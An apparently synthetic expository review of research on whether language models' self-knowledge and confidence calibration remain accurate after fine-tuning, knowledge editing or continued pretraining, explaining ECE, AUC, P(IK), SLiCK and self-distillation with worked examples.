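# Whether a language model's self-knowledge stays accurate after its knowledge is edited or updated

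## What a model's self-knowledge is and how an update can make it wrong

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and, in doing so, stores many facts in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In research on these models, self-knowledge means the ability to tell which questions the model can answer correctly and which it cannot. Developers often update a model's knowledge by training it on new documents, correcting single facts, or continuing its original training. Each of these updates changes which questions the model can answer correctly, and its self-knowledge may or may not change to match.

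*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) checked whether the probabilities that three early models (T5, BART and GPT-2) gave their answers matched how often those answers were right, and found that they mostly did not. Most later work on self-knowledge starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. It treated self-knowledge as one part of honesty, alongside truthfulness and non-deceptiveness, and found that large models could often judge their own answers and could learn to predict which questions they would get right. *SKILL-RAG* (2025) credits Kadavath and colleagues with introducing the concept for language models. It also quotes a narrower definition from Yin and colleagues, "the ability to recognize what one does not know".

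### Being right, knowing it, and saying so

A model that answers 30 of 100 trivia questions correctly and can pick out exactly those 30 has perfect self-knowledge on that test, even though it knows little. A standard test of factual knowledge would rank it far below a model that answers 90 correctly but doesn't indicate which 10 are wrong, because such tests count only right answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) therefore measures both accuracy and how well confidence matches accuracy. Models trained to fill in blanks, such as BERT, were far more overconfident than models trained to continue text, even where both recalled facts about equally well.

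The literature on honesty uses "self-expression" in two ways. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, divide honesty into self-knowledge and self-expression, by which they mean faithfully stating the facts one knows. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, make the same division but use self-expression to mean conveying awareness of one's limits, for example by answering "I don't know". The second definition is more helpful for studying updates because it lets us describe a model whose internal activity separates known from unknown questions while all its answers sound equally sure.

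*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes a test of honest expression that a model can pass even when its answer is wrong. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

### Five ways to read confidence

A confidence estimate is a number for how likely an answer is to be correct. Researchers calculate it in five main ways, which do not always give the same result.

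The oldest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole. This probability depends on the answer's wording as well as the fact it states. Jiang and colleagues show a question about a character who had practised for months, where the correct answer "devoted" got a probability of 0.04 and its near-synonym "dedicated" got 0.94. Kadavath and colleagues avoided part of this problem with a measure they named P(True). They showed the model a question with its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "True".

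Confidence can be estimated from outside the model by measuring how often repeated samples agree. One asks the same question ten times, groups the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. Rephrasing the question also helps. When Kissling and colleagues averaged a model's answer probabilities over five phrasings, counting only those that produced the chosen answer, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy for one 12-billion-parameter model fell from 19 points to 5. Measuring agreement cannot catch an error the model repeats every time.

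The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. A typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), shows the model its answer and asks for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Models tend to answer near the top of such scales. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that the model it examined expressed false certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it replied in words, and in 80% when it had to give a number. Still, the number is not arbitrary. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced it to an evaluation that the model forms while answering and stores just after the answer. This evaluation contains information beyond the token probabilities.

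A trained estimator learns the task from examples. Kadavath and colleagues built one called P(IK), short for "the probability that I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and recorded the share that were right. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict that share from the question alone. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, their largest model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the extra output is a weighted sum of the values in the model's last internal state, and training changes the layers below so that the useful signals collect in that state.

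A probe also reads internal states, but without changing the model. The researcher records the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a question), labels each case as right or wrong, and fits a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the model, though the model may not use it when it answers.

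In practice, the choice of method depends heavily on cost and access. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that stated confidence numbers and repeated samples need only the model's text, so they work on closed commercial systems, though sampling multiplies the cost by the number of samples. Answer probabilities are available only if the provider releases them. Probes need the model's activations, which outsiders can get only when its weights are public.

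### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. An update can break this match by changing what the model knows without changing its confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 80% confidence and gets 80 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it still reports 80% confidence after an update but gets only 64 of the same questions right, it is overconfident by 16 points. If the update instead teaches it useful facts and it gets 92 right, still at 80% confidence, it is underconfident by 12 points.

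Gaps of this size are common even when no update is involved. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on a question-answering test and was right about 82% of the time. By contrast, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, found that the stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was lower than its accuracy on all four types of question.

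The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. All the answers in the example fall into one group, so the ECE is 0 before the update, 0.16 after the harmful one and 0.12 after the useful one. The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report a signed gap, which is +0.16 and −0.12 in these two cases. Lin and colleagues note that ECE also depends on the number of groups and where their edges lie, and that in some comparisons these choices change which method looks best.

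The model that started out perfectly calibrated had a more basic limit. It gave 80% confidence to all 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, so its confidence couldn't be used to pick out the errors. It was calibrated but lacked discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

AUC, which many papers call AUROC, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. For the model that always reports 80%, every comparison is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. A second model also gets 80 of 100 right, but it gives 90% confidence to 80 answers, of which 72 are right, and 40% to the other 20, of which 8 are right. Its ECE is also 0. Of the 1,600 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has higher confidence in 864, the two tie in 672, and the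 wrong one has higher confidence in 64. Counting half the ties, the AUC is (864 + 336) / 1,600 = 0.75.

An update can also worsen a model's calibration without changing how well its confidence ranks its answers. If an update lowered all of that model's confidences by 30 points and left its answers alone, its AUC would stay at 0.75 while its ECE rose from 0 to 0.30. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent case of poor calibration with a useful ranking. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to pick open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 problems that passed the researchers' checks, it predicted a success rate of 61.7% and achieved 10.3%, but its AUC was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated 75% or higher and only five of the other 70. These were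 research problems that the model had chosen itself, and it solved only nine in total, so the results are weak evidence about factual recall.

How much discrimination a model needs depends on its use. Yona and colleagues put typical AUCs for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate, and found that reducing errors to 5% through abstention (declining to answer) meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Even at an AUC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%. An update that reduces a model's discrimination therefore leaves its users with more errors or more abstentions, whatever happens to its calibration.

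### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

An estimator can get a good AUC while relying little on what the model itself knows. Some questions are hard for nearly everyone, so an estimator that has learned to give low scores to obscure names and high scores to capital cities will separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well for almost any model. This may go unnoticed until an update teaches the model a new fact. A question about that fact looks as hard as before, so the estimator may still give it a low score even though the model now knows the answer.

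Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only how difficult a question is. They took two models of the same size and design that had trained on different text, and looked only at trivia questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Only model A got 650 of these questions right, and only model B got the other 826 right. If P(IK) measured difficulty alone, each model would score the two sets about equally. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on its own set and 41% on A's. So P(IK) depended on the particular model, but only to a small degree.

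They also built an estimator of model A's knowledge on top of model B. Its AUC was 0.863, the same as that of an estimator built on A. For predicting B's knowledge, an estimator built on B did better than one built on A (0.872 against 0.846). The two experiments suggest that most of what such an estimator picks up is common to both models, and that common part is the least likely to change when one model learns or forgets something.

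*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) defines a self-report as grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. In experiments that insert concepts into a model's activations, grounded reports occur, but unreliably. Updating a model's knowledge is a similar intervention on a larger scale. It changes the state, so a grounded confidence estimate has to change in response.

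### Three kinds of update

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a firm's documents or a set of medical questions. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, uses fewer computing resources. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with an inner dimension of 8 adjusts about 65,500. Because the model's answers depend on the sum, keeping W fixed does not by itself preserve what the model could do before. Besides teaching models facts, researchers use LoRA to train confidence estimators.

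Knowledge editing is meant to change individual facts in a model while leaving everything else as it was. To update the name of a company's chief executive, for example, an algorithm computes a change to a few weight matrices that makes the new name the likely answer. The method is attractive because it requires no training run and developers know exactly which facts should differ afterwards. They can repeat the operation for other facts, one at a time or in batches, and the changes accumulate in the same matrices.

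Continued pretraining trains a model further on its original task, predicting ordinary text, using more or newer text. No one specifies in advance which facts will change. The model learns some facts, forgets others, and improves on many it half knew. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers compare the same model at several stages. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers continue pretraining because events make old facts outdated and because a model for scientific work has to keep up with a growing literature.

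### Where self-knowledge can fail

When an update changes a fact, the model's confidence should track whether it gives the new answer. Confidence may stay low for a fact the model has just learned. It may also be high for a fact the model has only partly learned, so that it gives the new chief executive's name in response to one phrasing of the question and the old name in response to another. Familiarity could also mislead the model. Lindsey cites research that found circuits (groups of connected components) that help models distinguish known from unknown entities. If an edit gives a famous company a new chief executive, the company stays as familiar as before, so a confidence estimate that relies on familiarity would hardly change.

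Untouched facts, which the update was not meant to change, are harder to check because there are so many of them. Facts share weights, so changing one can disturb others. If a model loses a fact but keeps its old confidence, it makes a confident error on a subject that nobody thought to recheck. An average over all facts can hide such errors. Suppose an updated model answers 50 questions about changed facts and 50 about untouched ones, all at 80% confidence, and gets all 50 of the changed facts right but only 30 of the untouched ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Only measuring the two groups separately shows that it is underconfident by 20 points on the changed facts and overconfident by 20 on the untouched ones.

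A model's internal states can still separate what it knows from what it doesn't when what it says no longer reflects this difference. The gap can be wide even without an update. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B under 19 levels and types of image damage. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 throughout, even when only 22% of its answers were right, while a confidence measure taken from inside the model detected errors with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.99. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that models encode correctness and stated confidence in separate directions of their internal space, which may explain how training could damage one and spare the other. Abstention also seems to draw on more than one signal. In the four models that *Causal Evidence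 that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined, stated confidence and probability-based confidence correlated only at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict when a model would decline to answer.

An update can also make the tools around a model inaccurate. These tools include probes, trained estimators kept from an earlier version, formulas that correct raw confidence scores, rules to answer only above a certain score, and methods that return a set of answers built to contain the right one at a promised rate. All of them rely on numbers fitted to the old model, which the update does not change. A probe may misread activations that have shifted, and a cut-off that once let through answers that were correct 95% of the time may now let through less accurate ones. Wang and colleagues argue that many different confidence functions fit one version of a model equally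 well, but only some of them rely on signs of knowledge that would carry over to the next version. A good score on the old model doesn't show which ones these are. If an old tool fails but works after being refitted on the updated model, the information was still in the model and the tool had gone out of date.

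## Fine-tuning on new facts and the errors that follow

The most direct way to teach a model new facts is to fine-tune it on questions and answers about them. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, warned that this kind of training teaches a model to imitate human experts who may know more than it does. Other researchers later suggested that a model trained to state facts it has no basis for would learn a general habit of answering without knowing. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model.

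### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

The test depended on finding out what the model already knew. Gekhman and colleagues devised a method for this called SLiCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen examples of similar questions with their answers. Under each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all. They then sorted the facts into four grades:

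- HighlyKnown: the most likely answer is right under every prompt. Asked who founded Science of Mind, the model always answered Ernest Holmes.
- MaybeKnown: the most likely answer is right under some prompts. For the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes answered Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan.
- WeaklyKnown: the most likely answer is never right, but at least one random sample is.
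- Unknown: none of the 170 answers is right.

In Gekhman and colleagues' dataset, 24% of the facts were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. SLiCK requires the correct answers, so it measures knowledge, not self-knowledge. In a preliminary comparison, they sorted the facts by the P(True) score the model gave to the correct answer. When both methods marked the same number of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of those marked by P(True) than by SLiCK, so the model's own judgement was a less accurate guide to which facts it didn't know.

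### Slow to learn and harmful once learned

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size, with the share of Unknown facts ranging from none to all. The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training set), when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. At that point the Unknown examples had done almost no harm, since removing them barely changed the accuracy. After 50 epochs the model had learned everything in the set, and the harm was clear and grew with the share of Unknown facts.

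A simple linear formula described most of the variation in test accuracy, with an R² of 0.86:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of it lowers accuracy by about 4 points. In the actual run with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the training set, though the coefficient was smaller (−3.0). For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

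These averages include many questions the model could never answer, which hides how much accuracy it lost on facts it knew well. When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on Unknown facts, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 epochs. A confidence estimate made before such training would be nearly 100% for these facts, which would now be far too high. Gekhman and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's own confidence fell too.

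In one variant that bears on self-knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to every Unknown question in the half-and-half set with "I don't know". At the early peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 epochs it answered 55.6% and still got 61.8% of those right, so accuracy on answered questions no longer fell late in training.

The higher accuracy comes partly from answering fewer questions. Per 100 questions at the early peak, the ordinary model gave 43 right answers and 57 wrong ones, while the relabelled model gave about 36 right, 22 wrong and 41 refusals. The relabelled model therefore lost roughly 7 right answers and avoided about 35 wrong ones. If it had refused the same number of questions at random, it would have lost about 18 right answers. None of the test questions had appeared in training, so the model must have used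 some signal of which ones it was likely to get wrong. That signal could be self-knowledge, or it could largely reflect which questions are hard for any model, as with Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK). Relabelling teaches a model to abstain, but ordinary fine-tuning can remove "I don't know" answers that the model already gives.

### Eight thousand known facts and eight thousand new ones

Gekhman and colleagues had tested only a single closed model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment on models with public weights, chiefly the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They used SLiCK to pick 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, left out facts graded in between, and trained the model on all 16,000. They kept another set of HighlyKnown facts out of training. They use "hallucination" only for a wrong answer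 to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out known facts reached 93%. That accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated the training without the new facts, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed steady and ended at 95.8%, so the loss came from learning the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on held-out facts was 11 to 12 points lower after training with the new facts than after training without them.

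Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers but did not record confidence, so their figures don't show whether the model became overconfident about the facts it forgot. Accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%, a larger drop than for HighlyKnown facts, which ended at about 80%. WeaklyKnown facts, which the model had rarely got right, ended at about 14%. The grades assigned before fine-tuning therefore still ranked the three groups correctly, but they overstated how well the model knew the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts. They also can't be used to identify which HighlyKnown facts the model forgot.

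After fine-tuning, an earlier estimate of what a model knows can be too high for some facts and too low for others. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts alone, then regraded about 169,000 facts. Of the 34,426 that had been HighlyKnown, 27,282 (79%) kept that grade and the rest fell. But 19,059 of the 36,897 MaybeKnown facts rose to HighlyKnown, so the model knew more facts well than before. Some facts change grade even when the same model is graded twice, because the prompts and samples are random. Li, Fu and colleagues checked for this by regrading the original model, and attributed a significant part of the changes to the fine-tuning.

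### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

Developers often fine-tune a model to change its format or style, without needing it to learn new facts. For this case, Kaplan and colleagues tried training only part of the network. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately and seems to store many of the model's facts. Training only the attention blocks kept accuracy on held-out known facts at 93.1%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. Training only the feed-forward blocks gave nearly the same result as training the whole network.

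Freezing weights protected old facts by keeping the model from learning new ones, whichever weights were frozen. When Kaplan and colleagues trained smaller parts of the feed-forward block, the model learned 9% or 24% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones dropped to 91.8% or 88.3%, respectively. On the two larger models, training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, so they had to restrict training to a single matrix within it.

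To learn the new facts and keep the old ones, they used self-distillation, which trains a model while holding its outputs close to those of an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy called the teacher. The model they went on training is the student. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two parts:

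L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the student gives high probability to the correct next token. L_distill is a penalty for moving away from the teacher, and λ sets its weight. At each token the penalty is

τ² × KL(softmax(z_teacher / τ) ‖ softmax(z_student / τ))

averaged over the tokens of each example and over the examples in the batch. Here z stands for the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Dividing by the temperature τ makes the probabilities sharper when τ is below 1. Kaplan and colleagues used τ = 0.5, which turns an 80/20 split between two tokens into about 94/6. The factor τ² offsets the effect of this division on the size of the training signal.

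KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v. Suppose the teacher gives "Italy" 80% and "Greece" 20%, ignoring temperature. The divergence is 0 if the student gives the same probabilities, 0.19 if it gives each 50%, and 0.83 if it reverses the two. The teacher's probability weights each log ratio, so the divergence rises most when the student lowers the probability of an answer to which the teacher gave a high one.

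With λ = 1, accuracy on held-out known facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, and the student still learned 93.4% of the new facts. With a smaller λ, the student learned faster but forgot more, while a larger λ slowed learning. The table compares the methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
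| Feed-forward blocks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA (rank 64) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention blocks only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, no new facts in training | – | 95.8% |

The model still forgot a good deal with LoRA. Methods that penalise changes to the weights did no better, ending between 80% and 83%. Self-distillation instead penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training examples. The loss doesn't include the held-out facts, so they must benefit indirectly.

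In a further test with invented places, limiting the penalty to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position cut forgetting to about 3 points, almost as low as with the full penalty. Limiting it to 76 random tokens left forgetting at 10 points, the same as with ordinary training. Self-distillation apparently protects old facts by preserving the relative probabilities the teacher gives to plausible answers. Confidence measures based on answer probability depend on the same relative probabilities, so self-distillation might preserve those measures too. Kaplan and colleagues did not test this, though other researchers have measured calibration under a related method, on-policy self-distillation.

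Self-distillation also reduced the drop in accuracy on more realistic data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, accuracy on 229 factual questions ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary training and 1.7 points below its peak with self-distillation. Compared with the model before any fine-tuning, ordinary training lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, or about six questions.

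### Three explanations of the forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for these errors. The copied-behaviour explanation, which goes back to the problem Gao described, is that fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, so it learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The capacity explanation is that a model has limited room for facts, so new ones push out old ones. The interference explanation is that facts about similar things share internal representations, so learning one disturbs the others.

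The explanations predict different patterns of loss. If copied behaviour causes the loss, it should be the same whatever the new facts look like. If a shortage of capacity causes it, the loss should grow with the number of new facts, again regardless of what they look like. If interference causes it, the loss should occur only where new facts resemble old ones.

Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions by training a model on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Half the experiments used names made by joining pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model was given between a thousand and a million new facts and learned all of them in every case. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real, held-out places fell by 39 points. With a million random identifiers it fell by about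 4 points, and with fewer identifiers it fell by between 0 and 4. Replacing the real countries with invented or random ones made little difference, so the drop depended on the resemblance between the invented and real places.

Forgetting was greater for types of places that the model represented as more similar to real cities. Kaplan and colleagues created mixed types by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they compared the model's representations of each type with those of real cities using cosine similarity, which is 1 for representations that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities were 0.71 for fully name-like places, 0.64 and 0.58 for the mixed types, and 0.45 for random identifiers. After the model learned 10,000 facts of each type, forgetting was 10.3, 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1 points respectively.

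This is good evidence that interference caused most of the loss in these experiments. Limited capacity can't explain it, because a million facts about random identifiers should take up at least as much room as a million about name-like places. Each fact also picks one country out of about 200, which is less than 8 bits of information, so even a million of them probably use little of the capacity of a model with 1.5 billion weights. Capacity might still matter in a model closer to its limit.

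The evidence against copied behaviour is narrower, because the experiment shows only that a habit of answering doesn't explain the forgotten facts. The habit would show most clearly on questions the model could never answer, where it might start to guess instead of hesitating. Accuracy on known facts doesn't measure that. A model might also learn to guess only about things that resemble its training examples. Fine-tuning could therefore damage a model's knowledge through interference and its expression of uncertainty through copied behaviour.

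To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues use a simple model of memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has an internal representation k, called its key, and each answer has an output direction u. The memory is a matrix that adds up the products of u and k for all stored facts. Training on a new fact j adds another such product, which changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

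η × ⟨u_y, u_j − ū_j⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

The brackets measure the overlap between two representations, η is the learning rate, and ū_j is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last term is the overlap between the new subject and the old one. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two keys are similar. Teaching it that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece affects its answer for Milan much less.

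When a model is fine-tuned on many new facts, the risk of forgetting an old one grows with the number of new facts times the average squared overlap. The risk shrinks as the old answer's margin over the next-best answer increases. That margin is a kind of confidence, so the theory predicts that a model first forgets the facts it was least confident about, which is consistent with the greater losses among MaybeKnown facts.

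The theory is only a rough guide. At a similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers give a total overlap of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places can't exceed 10,000 even with perfect overlap. Yet the name-like places caused more than twice as much forgetting. Part of the measured similarity is probably a harmless baseline that any two strings share. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory predicts orderings, not exact amounts.

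### How the damage spreads

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, also found interference in a much smaller model, a 44-million-parameter network trained on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the training data helped the model recover but did not prevent the collapse. Further training on people it had already seen caused no such drop.

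The timing differs from the earlier experiments, in which the losses built up as the model learned the new facts. When trained only on Unknown facts, PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at its early peak. The small network was trained only on similarly worded biographies, which may have made its memory easier to disrupt.

The model's attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the main effects in a toy network without attention, and concluded that new entries were corrupting old ones in the feed-forward blocks.

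In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people with four attributes each (birth year, death year, university and major) and taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 people and kept the other 1,000 for testing. In the fine-tuning data, they replaced the known facts with unknown ones for one attribute at a time. Accuracy on test questions about that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world questions also fell, but by less.

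The mix of known and unknown facts within an attribute mattered more than the total number of new facts. Adding quite a few unknown universities harmed the model gradually if some known ones remained in the training data, but even a small number did severe harm when all of them were unknown. A small batch of records of an entirely new kind may therefore do more damage than its size suggests.

As errors rose, the model paid less attention to the person's name in the question. Dang and colleagues then added a KL penalty that kept the attention blocks' outputs close to their original values, and errors fell on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the name dropped further even as accuracy improved, so weaker attention to names can't be the whole cause of the errors. This study's models and tasks differ too much from those of Zucchet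 and colleagues to settle which account is right.

Similar wording also helped spread the errors. Dang and colleagues trained the model on a reasoning task with unknown facts and tested it on variants of that task. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on variants with similar wording, whether or not the meaning was the same, and by 6 to 7 points on variants with different wording. Similar names can't explain the difference, because the same invented people appeared throughout. It seems that new facts can interfere with old ones through either the subject of a question or its phrasing.

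Some knowledge that seems lost is still in the model. Dang and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts until the end of training, when they added known facts amounting to 20% of the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained on known facts throughout, and was clearly higher than when they shuffled the same known facts in with the unknown ones. Accuracy also recovered on attributes that the added facts did not cover, so the model had not simply relearned the answers. A test taken just before the known facts were added would have counted this knowledge as forgotten, and that estimate would soon have been wrong.

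### Measuring confidence directly

Unlike most of these experiments, the study by Zucchet and colleagues measured confidence. They tested the model on people it had never encountered. For such a person, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving each employer or birthplace a probability equal to how common it is in the data. The resulting loss is a baseline for having no knowledge of the individual, and a higher loss means the model puts too much probability on particular answers. For example, if there were 50 equally common universities, giving each the same probability would produce a loss of 3.9, while putting 90% on one picked at random would produce an average loss of about 6.1.

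Early in pretraining, the network's loss on people absent from its training data matched the baseline. That loss rose above the baseline as soon as it began to learn facts about the people in the data, so the network became overconfident about people it did not know. It was still less confident about them than about people it had seen, which means its confidence, though poorly calibrated, partly distinguished the known from the unknown. This is direct evidence about self-knowledge, but only for a tiny model and invented people.

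In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured calibration after fine-tuning Llama3-8B on six mixtures of known and unknown examples from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The more known examples a mixture contained, the worse the calibration, which seems to contradict the work on forgetting. On known data, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, until the model gave over 85% confidence to right and wrong answers alike. On unknown data, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the AUC was 0.85 for the model trained on unknown data and 0.77 for the one trained on known data. Calibration followed the same pattern with other models and with open-ended medical questions.

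Both sets of results can be true, because a model can make more errors and still be better calibrated if its confidence falls to match. The teams also tested different things. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested performance on the fine-tuning task and similar tasks, whereas Kaplan and colleagues tested facts the model had known before fine-tuning. Neither team measured confidence on facts that fine-tuning had made the model forget, where an unnoticed fall in self-knowledge would do the most harm.

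Removing a quarter of the known examples improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another. Wang, Shi and colleagues got better results by identifying known examples during training and penalizing excessive confidence only on those. With one version of this method, the ECE of Llama2-13B on OpenBookQA fell from 0.21 to 0.03, while accuracy rose from 73.6% to 77.4%.

A model's ability to judge answers may also outlast its ability to produce them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They asked the models to produce each answer, such as the cure for an invented disease, and, in separate questions, to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. The models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce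 the old answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

P(True) relies on the same kind of judgement as this test, so a model that has forgotten how to produce an answer might still recognise that the answer it now gives is wrong. The test was probably easier than self-checking, however, because the researchers supplied the wrong answers. A model checking itself has to reject an answer it has just found likely enough to give.

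The results were worse when the training changed a fact instead of adding unrelated ones. After learning a new cure for the same disease, the models gave the new cure when asked for one, but when asked whether each cure was correct, they accepted both the new and the old. The training text included no statement that the old answer was now false, and real documents seldom include one. A high P(True) would then show only that an answer had been correct at some time.

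Davidson and colleagues found a weaker form of the same confusion in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using weekly music charts. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later. Whether a model abstained also depended on the form of the question. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, declined most requests to state facts about subjects with little documentation, but did not decline when asked to judge a proposed answer.

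## What a fine-tuned model still knows about its own knowledge

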